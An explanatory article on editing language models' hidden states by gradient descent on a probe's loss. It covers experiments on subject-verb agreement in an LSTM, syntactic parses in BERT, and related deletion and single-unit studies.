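# Editing a language model's hidden states by gradient descent on a probe's loss

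## What a probe shows and what it leaves open

A language model is a neural network that assigns probabilities to words in context. As it processes a sentence, it computes long lists of numbers called hidden states. A small classifier, called a probe, can often learn to predict facts about the sentence from these states, such as whether the subject is singular or which words belong together. To edit a hidden state by gradient descent, researchers change it in small steps until the probe's prediction changes, then let the model continue from the edited state and see how this affects its output. Giulianelli, Harding and colleagues (2018), in *Under the Hood*, used the method to correct grammatical number inside an LSTM, an older type of network. Tucker, Qian and Levy (2021), in *What if This Modified That?*, used it to change the parse of a sentence inside BERT, a network that Google released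 in 2018. A probe alone cannot show whether a model uses syntax, so these edits test whether the model's output depends on an internal representation of sentence structure.

### Language models and their hidden states

A next-word model receives the beginning of a sentence and gives a probability to every word that could follow. After "the children went outside to", a well-trained model gives "play" a high probability. A masked-word model such as BERT receives a sentence with a word blanked out and gives probabilities for the blank. Both are trained on text without grammatical annotation, so any grammar they acquire comes from that text and from very general features of their design, as Linzen and Baroni (2020) stress in *Syntactic Structure from Deep Learning*.

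The network is a stack of layers. Each layer multiplies its input numbers by weights, adds up the products and passes the sums through a simple non-linear function. Training sets the weights to reduce the loss, a number that measures how far the network's output is from the desired output. The gradient of the loss gives, for each weight, how quickly the loss rises or falls as that weight increases slightly. Gradient descent repeatedly moves every weight a small step in the direction that lowers the loss.

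The hidden state is the vector, or ordered list of numbers, that the network holds for a word at a given layer or time step. An LSTM (long short-term memory network) reads from left to right. After each word, it computes a new hidden state from the previous one and the new word's vector, while gates with their own weights control how much older information stays. Earlier words can affect the next prediction only through this state and a second vector, the memory cell. A transformer, such as BERT or a GPT model, instead holds a vector for every word at every layer, and uses a mechanism called attention to compute each word's vector from the vectors of many words at the layer below. An edit to a hidden state therefore carries forward through the later words in an LSTM, and up through the remaining layers in a transformer.

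### Agreement and attachment

Subject-verb agreement is one of two constructions that recur in this research. An English verb agrees in number with the main noun of its subject, as in "the key is" and "the keys are", even when other words separate them. *Assessing the Ability of LSTMs to Learn Syntax-Sensitive Dependencies* (Linzen, Dupoux and Goldberg, 2016) gives the example "the keys to the cabinet are on the table". The last noun before the verb is the singular "cabinet", so a model that simply copied that noun's number would produce "is". A noun like "cabinet", which stands between the main noun and the verb and differs from the main noun in number, is called an agreement attractor.

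Attractors matter because most sentences are too easy to show whether a network uses syntax. Linzen and colleagues trained an LSTM on Wikipedia sentences to predict whether the coming verb would be singular or plural, and it erred in 0.83% of cases. A baseline network that received only the common nouns, in their original order, erred in 4.2%, so about 95% of the verbs could be predicted without syntax. When the last noun before the verb was an attractor, the baseline erred in 46.4% of cases, while the full network erred in 6.5% of cases with singular subjects and 5.4% with plural ones. With four attractors, the full network's error rate rose to 17.6%.

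In 2016, language models without this special training did worse than chance on the harder cases. According to Linzen and Baroni, Kristina Gulordava and colleagues found in 2018 that LSTMs trained only on next-word prediction were highly accurate at long-distance agreement in four languages. Those networks had either some representation of the subject or a good substitute for one, but we can't determine which from their output.

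The other construction is attachment ambiguity, where a phrase can belong to two different parts of a sentence. Tucker and colleagues use "the girl saw the boy with the telescope". If "with the telescope" attaches to "saw", the girl looked through it; if it attaches to "the boy", he was holding it. The words are the same in both readings, and only the parse, the tree that records which words go together, differs. Either answer to "who had the telescope?" is acceptable, whereas agreement has a right answer and one can count errors. The interesting question here is therefore whether a model's answer matches the parse in its hidden states.

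### Readable, and perhaps unused

To build a probe (Giulianelli and colleagues call it a "diagnostic classifier"), researchers run a trained language model over a thousand or more sentences, save the hidden states, and label each state with the property of interest. They then train a small classifier to predict the label from the state, keeping the language model's weights fixed, and test it on new sentences. If its accuracy is well above chance, the hidden states contain information about the property.

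Tucker and colleagues argue against the usual reading of probe results. They point out that sentences contain syntax, so a state that encodes a sentence can carry its syntax without the model relying on it. A powerful probe may even do the parsing itself.

A probe can also succeed by detecting something that is only correlated with its target. Amini, Pimentel and colleagues (2022) measured this for Spanish in *Naturalistic Causal Probing for Morpho-Syntax*. Their probes predicted grammatical gender from sentence-level states with more than 90% accuracy. The researchers then added altered copies of the sentences, switching only the gender of a noun and of the words that agree with it, which produced sentences like "the man gave birth to six babies". On this mixture, accuracy fell to around 60%, close to chance, so much of the earlier accuracy had come from context.

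An experiment on Basque ties the gap between what a probe can read and what a model uses more closely to the model's mistakes. Basque marks the role and number of a noun phrase with suffixes, and the verb agrees with its subject, object and indirect object. In *Can LSTM Learn to Capture Agreement?*, Ravfogel, Tyers and Goldberg (2018) removed these suffixes from Wikipedia sentences and trained a bidirectional LSTM to restore them. Linking each noun to its verb helps with this task. They then trained probes to predict, from the hidden state at a word, whether the closest verb was the one the word belonged to.

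| Verb in the sentence | Probe | Accuracy where the LSTM chose the wrong suffix | Accuracy where it chose the right one | Always guessing the commoner answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *da* ("is") | linear | 56.2% | 70.2% | 62.4% |
| | one hidden layer | 69.3% | 75.6% | 62.4% |
| *zen* ("was") | linear | 52.8% | 66.5% | 61.9% |
| | one hidden layer | 71.5% | 75.4% | 61.9% |
| *ziren* ("were") | linear | 57.8% | 70.1% | 59.8% |
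| | one hidden layer | 72.3% | 77.8% | 59.8% |

When the LSTM produced the wrong suffix, the non-linear probe was still right about 70% of the time, although the LSTM's own suffix predictor was also a small non-linear network reading the same state. That is a modest 7 to 12.5 points better than guessing, and the margin is rough because the guessing rates are not specific to the LSTM's errors. The linear probe did worse than guessing on those errors, so how much information can be found in a state depends a good deal on what is used to read it. Both probes did better where the LSTM was right. The Basque team took this as a possible sign of a causal link between finding the verb and restoring the suffix. They may be right, but we would also expect the same pattern if some sentences are hard for both the LSTM and the probes.

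### Changing the state

An intervention can test whether the model uses the information a probe finds. We let the model process a sentence up to some layer or word, replace the hidden state $h$ with a changed state $h'$, let the model continue, and compare the output with that of an unedited run. The words and the weights are the same in both runs, so any difference in output comes from the change to the state. In the telescope sentence, suppose a probe attaches "with the telescope" to "the boy" and the edit moves the phrase to "saw". If the model uses that parse to answer questions, its answer to "who had the telescope?" should shift from the boy towards the girl.

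*Amnesic Probing* (Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2020) tested how well BERT could predict words after a property was deleted from its final hidden states. The team trained a linear probe for the property, removed the directions it relied on, and repeated this until no linear probe could do better than guessing the most common label. Before deletion, probes found the starts of phrases with 85.1% accuracy and the ends with 83.1%, against about 59% for guessing. Yet BERT's word prediction accuracy, originally 94.0%, was 94.2% after starts were deleted and 94.3% after ends were deleted. On the harder task of predicting a word hidden from BERT, accuracy fell by 0.8 and 1.5 points. With the word visible, deleting coarse part-of-speech information (noun, verb and so on) reduced accuracy from 94.1% to 61.9%. Across six properties, probe accuracy did not correlate with the effect of deletion. Elazar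 and colleagues caution that their method deletes only what linear probes can find, and that BERT may have used phrase boundaries in earlier layers.

Deleting a property from a hidden state can show that the property matters, but grammar doesn't determine what the output should be for a sentence without a parse. Changing the property to another value is a sharper test, because one can work out beforehand which output should follow. In "the skater the officers love ___ happy", the blank lies outside the relative clause "the officers love", so the correct verb is "is". In *Counterfactual Interventions Reveal the Causal Effect of Relative Clause Representations*, Ravfogel, Prasad and colleagues (2021) changed BERT's state at the blank so that linear probes placed it inside the clause, where the verb would have to be "are" to agree with "officers". They found eight directions that separate words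 inside relative clauses from words outside, flipped the sign of the state's component along each direction where it was wrong, and multiplied all eight components by four.

In the twelve-layer version of BERT, the probability of the wrong verb form started at about 8%, and this edit raised it by up to 14 percentage points. The opposite edit lowered it by at most 2 points because there was little error to remove, but by up to 16 points in sentences that BERT had originally got wrong. The edits had the predicted effect only in layers 5 to 8, although probes could detect the clause boundaries accurately at every layer.

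A gradient edit also rewrites, but it finds the new state by descending the probe loss, which measures how far the probe's prediction is from the label or parse that the researchers want. Take a linear probe that gives the probability of a plural subject as $p = \sigma(w \cdot h + b)$, where $w$ and $b$ are the probe's weights and $\sigma$ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. To make it read "plural", set the loss to $L = -\log p$, which is near zero when $p$ is near 1 and grows without limit as $p$ approaches 0. The gradient of $L$ with respect to the hidden state is $-(1-p)\,w$, so one step of size $\eta$ gives

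$$h' = h + \eta\,(1-p)\,w.$$

The state moves along $w$, the only direction that affects this probe's output, and the steps shrink as $p$ nears 1. Unlike in training, gradient descent changes the state and leaves the weights of the probe and model fixed. With a non-linear probe, the direction can change at every step. The procedure works for any probe with a gradient, including the structural probes of the 2021 BERT experiments, which predict positions and distances in a parse tree. But Ravfogel and colleagues, in their relative-clause paper, call gradient-based edits "expressive and powerful, but less controllable".

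Each result of such an experiment has a natural reading and at least one rival.

| After the edit | What it suggests | Another explanation |
|---|---|---|
| The probe's reading changes, and the output changes as grammar predicts | The model uses the property | The edit also changed something correlated with the property, and the output depends on that |
| The probe's reading changes, and the output does not | The probe reads information that the rest of the model ignores | The state holds a second copy of the information, which the edit missed |
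| The output changes in an unrelated way | The edit damaged the state | The model uses the property, but by some rule other than the grammatical one |

Amini and colleagues advise caution about any causal conclusion, even from a successful edit, because it is often impossible to make sure that an edit to hidden states has changed only the intended property. One partial check is to run the same edit where it should have no effect. The relative-clause edits passed this check. In sentences without an attractor, where the verb has the same form whichever noun it agrees with, they did not significantly change the probability of error.

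When an edit changes the probe's output but not the model's, Tucker and colleagues suspect that the probe over-interprets the state, doing the parsing itself. Work on redundant encoding in 2022 used probes trained with dropout to explore another explanation, that the model holds a second copy of the information which the edit misses. Negative results are also weaker evidence because the layers after the edit are non-linear and may transform the changed state in ways that a linear method cannot follow. For this reason, the relative-clause team trusts its positive findings more than its negative ones.

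An edit may change a model's output simply by damaging the hidden state, so the usual control is a random edit of the same size. This control can overturn a result. Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer (2025), in *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE*, repeated three of the deletion experiments on BERT, and in two of them random deletion did more harm than targeted deletion. Removing dependency labels, which name each word's grammatical relation to another word, cut word prediction accuracy from 94.1% to 8.7%, while removing random directions cut it to 4.7%. The original method needed 779 projections on states of 768 numbers, so little of the state can have survived in either case. Mean projection, a gentler technique that computes one direction per label from average states, needed 41. It lowered accuracy to 79.5%, while removing 41 random directions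 left it at 94.0%. BERT's word prediction therefore does seem to depend on dependency information, though far less than the first figures suggested.

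## 2018: correcting grammatical number inside an LSTM

Giulianelli and colleagues tried using gradient edits to improve subject-verb agreement in an LSTM. They ran the LSTM on a sentence as far as its subject, used probes to push its hidden state towards the correct grammatical number, and then continued to the verb. On 41 ordinary test sentences, the LSTM gave the correct verb form the higher probability 85.4% of the time, up from 78.1% without the edit. The sample was small and the edit depended on knowing the right answer in advance, which makes the result harder to interpret.

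### The network and its test sentences

The network came from Gulordava, Bojanowski and colleagues (2018), in *Colorless green recurrent networks dream hierarchically*, who trained it to predict the next word in Wikipedia text. It has two layers of 650 units, where a unit is one position in a layer's vectors. At each word, a layer updates its memory cell $c_t$ and computes its hidden state $h_t$ from the cell:

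$$c_t = f_t \circ c_{t-1} + i_t \circ \tilde{c}_t, \qquad h_t = o_t \circ \tanh(c_t)$$

The symbol $\circ$ means position-by-position multiplication, and $\tilde{c}_t$ is new content that the layer computes from its current input and its previous hidden state. The gates $f_t$, $i_t$ and $o_t$ hold numbers between 0 and 1. The forget gate $f_t$ controls how much of the old cell the layer keeps (despite the gate's name, a value of 1 keeps everything). The input gate $i_t$ controls how much new content the layer adds, and the output gate $o_t$ controls how much of the cell it passes to the hidden state. The network predicts the next word from the upper layer's hidden state.

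In "dogs in the neighbourhood often bark", a network might get the verb right just by learning that dogs, not neighbourhoods, bark. To remove such clues, Gulordava and colleagues collected 41 English sentences and made nine nonsense variants of each, 369 in all, by replacing every content word with a random word of the same part of speech and grammatical form. For example, "It presents the case for marriage equality and states" became "It stays the shuttle for honesty insurance and finds". At least three words separate the verb from the word it must agree with in number. The network passes if it gives the correct form, here "finds", a higher probability than "find".

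Always choosing the form that was more common in the training text was correct for 65.9% of the original sentences and 42.5% of the nonsense ones. An LSTM limited to five words at a time reached 70.2% and 58.2%. The five best full LSTMs averaged 81.0% and 74.1%, so they were using information that short stretches of words don't provide.

Only two English constructions met the researchers' criteria. In one, a clause separates the subject from its verb, as in "the girl the boys like is". In the other, two verbs share a subject, as in "presents ... and states", and the later verb has to match the earlier one. Judging from the published accuracies, about 25 of the 41 original sentences have the separating clause and about 16 have the paired verbs. The LSTMs scored 89.6% on the originals with the clause but only 67.5% on those with paired verbs. Gulordava and colleagues attribute the low score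 to ambiguous sentences such as "if you have any questions or need/needs", where "needs" could be another noun. So some of the errors an edit might correct here are not clearly grammatical errors.

When Giulianelli and colleagues ran the released network on these sentences, it scored 78.1% and 70.7%. They had no explanation for why these scores were lower than the published figures. A likely reason is that the published figures are averages over five networks, while theirs came from only one.

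### Where the probes found number

*Visualisation and 'diagnostic classifiers' reveal how recurrent and recursive neural networks process hierarchical structure* (Hupkes, Veldhoen and Zuidema, 2017) had already used probes to study networks too large to understand by plotting their activity. The networks calculated the value of spelled-out sums with brackets, and the probes tested which running totals the networks kept. Hupkes's doctoral dissertation, *Hierarchy and interpretability in neural models of language processing* (2020), explains that she and her co-authors chose linear probes because a probe should read information out and leave complex computation to the network. Giulianelli and colleagues, who include Hupkes and Zuidema, do not specify the form of their probes.

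They trained these probes on 1,000 Wikipedia sentences with five words between subject and verb. At every word, they saved the hidden state, the memory cell and the three gates from both layers, and labelled each vector by whether the main verb was singular or plural. They trained a separate probe for each of these ten kinds of vector. They then tested the probes on two groups of sentences, split by whether the network had preferred the right verb form.

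| Vector | Lower layer, network right | Lower layer, network wrong | Upper layer, network right | Upper layer, network wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden state | 0.74 | 0.57 | 0.90 | 0.62 |
| Memory cell | 0.76 | 0.58 | 0.91 | 0.65 |
| Forget gate | 0.69 | 0.55 | 0.86 | 0.61 |
| Input gate | 0.68 | 0.56 | 0.86 | 0.60 |
| Output gate | 0.69 | 0.56 | 0.87 | 0.60 |

These accuracies are averages over all the words in a sentence, and guessing would give 0.50. The upper layer's memory cell (layer 1, counting from 0) has the highest, 0.91 where the network was right and 0.65 where it was wrong. In the Basque experiment, by contrast, a non-linear probe did almost as well on the network's mistakes as on its successes. This LSTM's agreement errors seem to come largely from bad information in its state, so correcting the state might fix them.

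Accuracy was highest at or just after the subject and the verb, and lower in between. It was above chance even before the subject appeared. Hupkes suggests that earlier words indicate the number, since "a" can only precede a singular noun.

The drop in the middle of the sentence could mean that the network loses the number or stores it in a different form. To find out which, Giulianelli and colleagues used a technique from neuroscience. They chose sentences with the subject at position 0, an attractor at position 3 and the verb at position 6, trained a separate probe on the upper memory cell at each position, and tested every probe at every position. If the network encodes number the same way throughout, a probe trained at the subject should also work at the attractor.

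In sentences that the network got right, probes trained at the subject and at the verb did poorly at other positions, while those trained at positions 1 to 5 worked about equally well on one another's data. The researchers infer that the network encodes number in a short-lived "surface" form around the subject and a longer-lasting "deep" form over the words that follow. The probe trained at position 4 transferred best. At that position, Hupkes reports, probes predicted number with 92% accuracy from the upper hidden state and 90% from the upper memory cell, and a probe trained on one of these vectors was at least 85% accurate on the other.

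In sentences that the network got wrong, the probe's accuracy was already lower at the subject and the word after it, before any attractor appeared. After the attractor, it fell below chance. A two-way probe that does worse than guessing is more likely to be picking up the attractor's number, which is the opposite of the subject's, although Giulianelli and colleagues conclude that the state no longer contains any information about number. The lower accuracy at the subject matters most for the edit, because if the number is often badly encoded from the start, the subject is the natural place to repair it.

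### One step towards the right label

The edit had five steps.

1. The researchers trained four probes to predict number, one for the hidden state and one for the memory cell in each layer. The training sentences had five words between subject and verb, with an attractor three words after the subject.
2. They ran the network on a sentence from the Gulordava test and stopped it after the subject.
3. They applied the probes to the hidden state and memory cell, and computed the error between the predicted number and the correct one.
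4. They took the gradient of this error with respect to the state and moved the state one step in the direction that reduced it, with a step size of 0.5.
5. They let the network read the rest of the sentence from the changed state and compared the probabilities of the two verb forms.

Editing the memory cell as well as the hidden state makes sense because the LSTM carries the cell's content directly to the next word through the forget gate. Changing the hidden state alone would leave the old grammatical number in the cell.

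We can follow the arithmetic in a simplified example with a logistic probe, a cross-entropy loss and a state of two numbers. The real vectors have 650 numbers, and Giulianelli and colleagues do not state their error function. As before, one step towards "plural" adds $\eta\,(1-p)\,w$ to the state, where $p$ is the probe's probability of "plural".

Suppose that the probe has weights $w = (2, -1)$ and no bias, that the state is $h = (0.2, 0.6)$, and that the subject is plural. The probe's score is $w \cdot h = 0.4 - 0.6 = -0.2$, which gives $p = \sigma(-0.2) = 0.450$, a narrow vote for "singular". With $\eta = 0.5$ and $1 - p = 0.550$, the state moves by $0.275 \times (2, -1) = (0.55, -0.275)$:

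$$h' = (0.2, 0.6) + (0.55, -0.275) = (0.75, 0.325).$$

The new score is $1.5 - 0.325 = 1.175$, and the probability of "plural" rises to $0.764$.

The step moves the state only along $w$. The direction $(1, 2)$ is perpendicular to $w$, because $2 \times 1 - 1 \times 2 = 0$, and the state's dot product with it is $0.2 + 1.2 = 1.4$ before the step and $0.75 + 0.65 = 1.4$ after it. In a 650-dimensional state, a step on a linear probe's loss would leave the state unchanged along 649 independent directions perpendicular to $w$. If the network encodes grammatical number along any of them, the edit won't change that information.

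One step also may not change the probe's prediction. Starting from $h = (-1, 1)$, the score is $-3$ and the probability of "plural" is $0.047$. The same procedure raises the score to about $-0.62$ and the probability to $0.35$, so the probe still predicts "singular". In the 2021 tests of BERT's parses, the descent instead ran to convergence.

### Three sentences and eighteen

The test sets are small enough to convert the percentages back into sentences.

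| Test sentences | Right without the edit | Right with the edit | Net gain | Errors before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 41 original | 78.1% (32) | 85.4% (35) | 3 | 9 and 6 |
| 369 nonsense | 70.7% (261) | 75.6% (279) | 18 | 108 and 90 |

The edit removed a third of the errors on original sentences and a sixth of those on nonsense ones. These are net figures, so the edit may have corrected more sentences and spoiled a few others. Giulianelli and colleagues call the effect "very large" based on the original sentences, but three sentences out of 41 are weak evidence. Even if the edit corrected three and spoiled none, three fair coins would all land heads one time in eight. The 18 nonsense sentences are better evidence, and word associations help little there. They aren't fully independent, though, since the nine variants of a sentence share its structure, and the researchers report no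 significance test.

They also checked whether the edit had damaged the network. On a small set of sentences, it did not strongly affect perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts a text. In their example, "An official estimate issued in 2003 suggests", the edit comes after "estimate". The researchers label the word scores as perplexities, but the scores are negative, so they are almost certainly log-probabilities. The scores barely change for the words between subject and verb. The score for "in" goes from −1.243 to −1.268, and the score for "2003" goes from −3.951 to −3.97.

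At the verb, the unedited network scored the wrong form, "suggest", slightly higher (−5.698) than the right form, "suggests" (−5.753). The edit lowered "suggest" to −6.436 and raised "suggests" to −5.691. If these scores are natural logarithms, the probability of the wrong form fell by about half, the probability of the right form rose by only 6%, and the right form ended up about twice as likely as the wrong one. Because the two forms were nearly tied at the start, a small edit was enough to reverse their order. The researchers give no such figures for the whole test, so we can't tell how many of the 21 corrections also started from near ties.

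After the edit, probes also predicted the correct number more accurately at later words, and at some positions the improvement grew as the sentence went on. The improvement appeared in the gates as well, although the researchers had edited only hidden states and memory cells. Some change in the gates was inevitable because they depend on the previous hidden state, but the improvement several words later shows that the network carried the change forward.

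### Does the network use what the probes found?

Giulianelli and colleagues argue that the edit demonstrates that the representations they found play a causal role. Hupkes explains the reasoning in her dissertation. Other researchers had proposed control tasks, in which a probe has to learn arbitrary labels, to measure how easily a probe could learn to compute the number without relying on the network to encode it. Hupkes argues that a control task shows only what the probe could have learned, but if researchers can use the probe to change the network's behaviour on purpose, the information must be causally involved in that behaviour.

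The argument is good, and the results fit it. Damaging a state would normally make a network worse at agreement, but this network got better. The edit also changed the network's predictions for the verb while leaving its other predictions much the same.

Still, the researchers supplied the correct label for every sentence. That is legitimate in a test of causation, but it limits how far the edit can be said to improve a language model, because anyone who already knows the number of the verb doesn't need the model to predict it. (Work in 2022 returned to improving a model by editing, with question answering.) The researchers also chose the step size of 0.5 "empirically" and do not report which sentences they used to choose it. If they used the test sentences, the gains are somewhat overstated.

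They report no control in which the state is pushed towards the wrong label. Pushing a singular subject's state towards "plural" should make the network choose plural verbs, and they could have tested this on the 32 original and 261 nonsense sentences that the network already got right. Causing errors this way would be stronger evidence than correcting them, because the edit would have to outweigh everything else in the sentence that points to the right verb.

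The experiment also lacks a control that pushes the hidden state in a random direction. A random push should not systematically favour the correct verb, so I doubt it would have produced 18 net corrections. But if the two verb forms are nearly tied in many sentences, any small disturbance will change some of the network's choices, and we need to know how many before we can attribute the rest to grammatical number.

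It is also unclear where the researchers made the edit in the 16 or so originals with paired verbs, and in their nonsense variants. In these sentences, a verb sets the number, yet the researchers describe all 410 sentences as having a subject and a verb to match it.

If all these controls had come out well, the experiment would show that the LSTM uses a stored grammatical number when it chooses a verb, but not that it uses syntax. The hard part of agreement is finding the noun that the verb belongs to, and the researchers did this themselves when they stopped the network at the subject. A network that carried forward the number of the first noun in the sentence would respond to the edit in the same way.

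The remaining errors are just as hard to interpret. The edit left 90 of 108 errors on nonsense sentences, perhaps because one step was too small, because the attractor later overwrote the correction, or because the network also stored the number elsewhere.

### Evidence from removing single units

In *The emergence of number and syntax units in LSTM language models*, Lakretz, Kruszewski and colleagues (2019) studied the same LSTM without gradient edits. They set each of its 1,300 units to zero, one at a time, and measured agreement accuracy on sentences built from fixed templates, with 600 sentences for each combination of singular and plural nouns. Two units in the upper layer stood out. Zeroing unit 988 seriously reduced accuracy only when the subject was singular, and zeroing unit 776 did so only when it was plural.

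| Sentences like | Unit removed | Accuracy, full network | Accuracy, unit removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| the boy near the cars greets | 988 | 87.2% | 54.2% |
| the boy near the cars kindly greets | 988 | 91.2% | 54.0% |
| the boys near the car greet | 776 | 92.0% | 48.0% |
| the boys near the car kindly greet | 776 | 99.2% | 63.7% |
| the boys near Pat greet | 776 | 68.9% | 39.9% |
| the boys near the cars greet | 776 | 99.0% | 78.3% |
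| the Wikipedia sentences of Linzen and colleagues | 776 | 93.9% | 75.3% |

No other unit's removal consistently reduced accuracy to around chance when an intervening noun or name differed in number from the subject. In easy sentences such as "the boy probably greets", removing either unit lowered accuracy by less than 10 points. Setting a unit to zero is a crude intervention, but general damage to the network would not affect mainly plural subjects when one unit is removed and mainly singular subjects when the other is. This supports the 2018 conclusion that the network carries number from the subject to the verb and uses it there. This support is independent only in method, because both studies examined the same trained network and Hupkes worked on both. However, Lakretz and colleagues reproduced their main findings on networks they trained from other random starting points.

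When the LSTM reads a singular subject, unit 988's forget gate closes, which clears the cell, and its input gate opens, which stores the new number. The forget gate then opens and the input gate closes, so the cell keeps the number while the LSTM reads other nouns. Just before the verb, the output gate opens and the number influences the prediction. Unit 776 does the same for plural subjects.

The other units in the network encode the number of whichever noun came last. Lakretz and colleagues showed this by training a linear probe on all of these units at the subject and testing it at later words, in sentences where the two nouns differ in number. By the second noun, the probe consistently gave the wrong number. The same encoding may well explain why the 2018 probes fell below chance after an attractor. When the researchers removed ten of these short-range units, accuracy on the easy sentences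 fell significantly further than when they removed ten random units.

Because the network has two encodings of number, an agreement error need not start at the subject. Lakretz and colleagues noticed that the long-range units were almost always right even when the network chose the wrong verb, and they suspect interference from the short-range units. Hupkes followed this up in her dissertation and found that in template sentences like "the boy near the cars greets", the long-range units, 776 and 988, behaved almost identically whether the network succeeded or failed. In the more varied Wikipedia sentences of the 2018 study, they differed somewhat, mainly in the forget and output gates shortly before the verb. Bad encoding at the subject, which motivated the edit, therefore explains only some of the network's mistakes. Neither study reports how much the edit changed units 776 and 988, so it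 may have worked through them, the short-range units, or both.

Lakretz and colleagues also looked for what controls the gates and therefore determines which noun's number the network keeps. They trained a regression to predict from the hidden state how many phrases are still open at each word, a rough measure of depth in the parse tree. A small group of units had unusually large weights in this regression. One of them, unit 1150, stays active from the subject to its verb and drops sharply afterwards, even when another verb comes between them. Its connections to units 776 and 988 push their forget gates towards 1 and their input gates towards 0, so both units keep the subject's number instead of replacing it with that of a later noun.

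When the researchers removed the whole group, accuracy in sentences like "the boy near the cars greets" fell further than after random removals of the same size (p < 0.001), while the effect for "the boys near the car greet" was borderline (p = 0.052). They conclude that the LSTM has "to some extent" learned to build and use syntactic structure. They base this on the link between unit 1150 and the number units. The 2018 edit bypassed that part of the mechanism by starting from the correct noun.

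## 2021: changing the parse inside BERT

Tucker and colleagues edited BERT's representation of a sentence's structure, whereas the 2018 edit changed only the grammatical number of a subject that the researchers had found themselves. They took sentences with two valid parses, moved BERT's hidden states towards one parse or the other, and compared the outputs. In a BERT that fills in missing words, the predictions shifted as English grammar requires. In a BERT further trained to answer questions, the effects were small and inconsistent.

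### A tree as a set of distances

A parse involves every word in the sentence, whereas a probe for number predicts only one thing. Tucker and colleagues took their probes from *A Structural Probe for Finding Syntax in Word Representations* (Hewitt and Manning, 2019), which deals with dependency trees. In a dependency tree, every word except the one at the top, the root, is attached to another word, called its head. In "the dog ran", "the" is attached to "dog", and "dog" is attached to the root, "ran". The distance between two words is the number of edges on the path between them, and a word's depth is its distance from the root, so "the" has depth 2. The distances determine the whole tree except the direction of its edges, because two words are joined by an edge exactly when their distance is 1.

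The distance probe is a matrix $B$. It transforms the hidden states of two words, $h_i$ and $h_j$, and takes the squared length of the difference:

$$d_B(h_i,h_j)^2 = \big(B(h_i-h_j)\big)^{\top}\big(B(h_i-h_j)\big).$$

Training adjusts $B$ so that these numbers match the distances $d_T$ in hand-made parses. For a sentence of $|s|$ words, the probe loss is

$$L = \frac{1}{|s|^2}\sum_{i,j}\Big|\,d_T(w_i,w_j) - d_B(h_i,h_j)^2\,\Big|.$$

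The depth probe has its own matrix, $B$, and reads one word at a time. It predicts word $i$'s depth as $(Bh_i)^{\top}(Bh_i)$, the squared length of the transformed state. Its loss is the average gap between predicted and true depths.

Hewitt and Manning found that squared lengths fitted trees better than plain lengths, but left open why. Geometry may be part of the answer. A tree can be laid out so that every edge has its own direction, at right angles to all the others, and each word is one unit from its head in the direction of the edge joining them. By Pythagoras's theorem, the squared distance between any two words is then the number of edges between them.

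Hewitt and Manning tested the distance probe by joining the words it placed closest together into a tree. This recovered 82.5% of the correct edges from layer 15 of BERT-large. Joining each word to the next one recovered 48.9%, and the same kind of probe on a network with random weights in its contextual layer recovered 59.8%. At layer 16, the depth probe picked the right root for 90.1% of sentences. They also explained that tree distance would be useful for agreement because a verb is closer in the tree to its subject than to any attractor, even one right beside it in the sentence.

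### Moving the states towards a chosen parse

Tucker and colleagues split the model at layer $k$. The lower part, $M_{k-}$, turns the sentence into hidden states $z_k$, one vector for each word, and the upper part, $M_{k+}$, turns those states into the output. They trained a probe $f$ on the states at layer $k$. For each test sentence, they copied the real states into $z'$ and changed $z'$ by following the gradient

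$$\nabla_{z'}\,L\big(f(z'),\,p\big),$$

where $p$ is the set of depths or distances in the parse they wanted. They then ran the upper layers on the result, the counterfactual embedding, and compared $M_{k+}(z')$ with the model's ordinary output $M_{k+}(z_k)$.

The formula for the linear distance probe shows how the states move. If the probe places words $i$ and $j$ closer together than the chosen parse requires, a step of plain gradient descent on this pair changes the first state to

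$$h_i + c\,B^{\top}B\,(h_i-h_j),$$

where $c$ is a small positive number that depends on the step size. This increases the distance that the probe reads. If the words are too far apart, the plus sign becomes a minus and they move together. Each word belongs to many pairs, so its state moves according to the sum of these pushes and pulls.

The 2018 edit took a single step of size 0.5. Tucker and colleagues instead used Adam, a form of gradient descent that adapts the step size for each number in the state, with a learning rate of 0.0001. They stopped when the probe loss had not improved for 5,000 updates in a row. Limits between 50 and 5,000 updates gave similar results. One edit took less than a minute on a desktop graphics card, and batches of 80 averaged under a second per edit.

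The researchers tried four probes: a linear depth probe, a linear distance probe, and distance probes with two and three layers. The multi-layer probes have 1,024 hidden units per layer and a non-linear function that turns negative numbers into zero. Multi-layer depth probes gave similar results to the linear one, so the researchers left them out. They trained a separate probe of each kind on each of the model's 25 layers, a count that seems to include the vectors entering the first layer. The training data was 5,000 sentences from the Penn Treebank, a collection of text with hand-made parses.

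### What the edit has to change

The sentence "The woman saw the boy and the dog ___ falling" can be parsed in two ways. With "was" in the blank, it joins two clauses, "the woman saw the boy" and "the dog was falling". With "were", it joins two nouns, "the boy" and "the dog", so the woman saw that both were falling.

To count the edges, we assume that the blank is the head of its clause and attaches to "saw" in both parses. In the parse with joined clauses, "boy" attaches to "saw" as its object, and "dog" attaches to the blank as its subject. In the parse with joined nouns, "boy" attaches to the blank, and "dog" attaches to "boy".

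| Pair of words | Distance with joined clauses ("was") | Distance with joined nouns ("were") |
|---|---|---|
| boy, dog | 3 | 1 |
| dog, blank | 1 | 2 |
| boy, blank | 2 | 1 |
| saw, boy | 1 | 2 |
| saw, dog | 2 | 3 |
| saw, blank | 1 | 1 |

"Boy" and "dog" are one edge apart in the parse that joins the nouns and three edges apart in the parse that joins the clauses, where the path between them runs through "saw" and the blank.

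Hewitt and Manning trained their probes on Stanford Dependencies, which normally makes "falling" the head and "was" or "were" its dependent. Under that scheme, the distance between "dog" and the blank goes from 2 to 3 instead of from 1 to 2, while the distance between "boy" and "dog" still goes from 3 to 1. Every change in the table keeps its size and direction, so the choice of convention matters little for a distance probe. Hewitt and Manning similarly call decisions about the heads of such phrases "somewhat arbitrary".

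The right-angle layout illustrates the edit. Suppose "saw" is at the origin and $a$, $b$ and $c$ are unit vectors at right angles to one another. With joined clauses, "boy" is at $a$, the blank is at $b$ and "dog" is at $b+c$, so the squared distance between "boy" and "dog" is $|a-b-c|^2 = 3$. The nouns can be joined by keeping the blank at $b$ and moving "boy" to $a+b$ and "dog" to $a+b+c$. The squared distance between "boy" and "dog" is then $|c|^2 = 1$, and the other distances also match the table.

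This solution leaves the blank's state unchanged, but gradient descent will not generally find such a solution. At the start, the blank is too far from "boy" and too close to "dog" for the new parse, so the first step also moves the blank's state. This matters because BERT predicts the missing word from that state.

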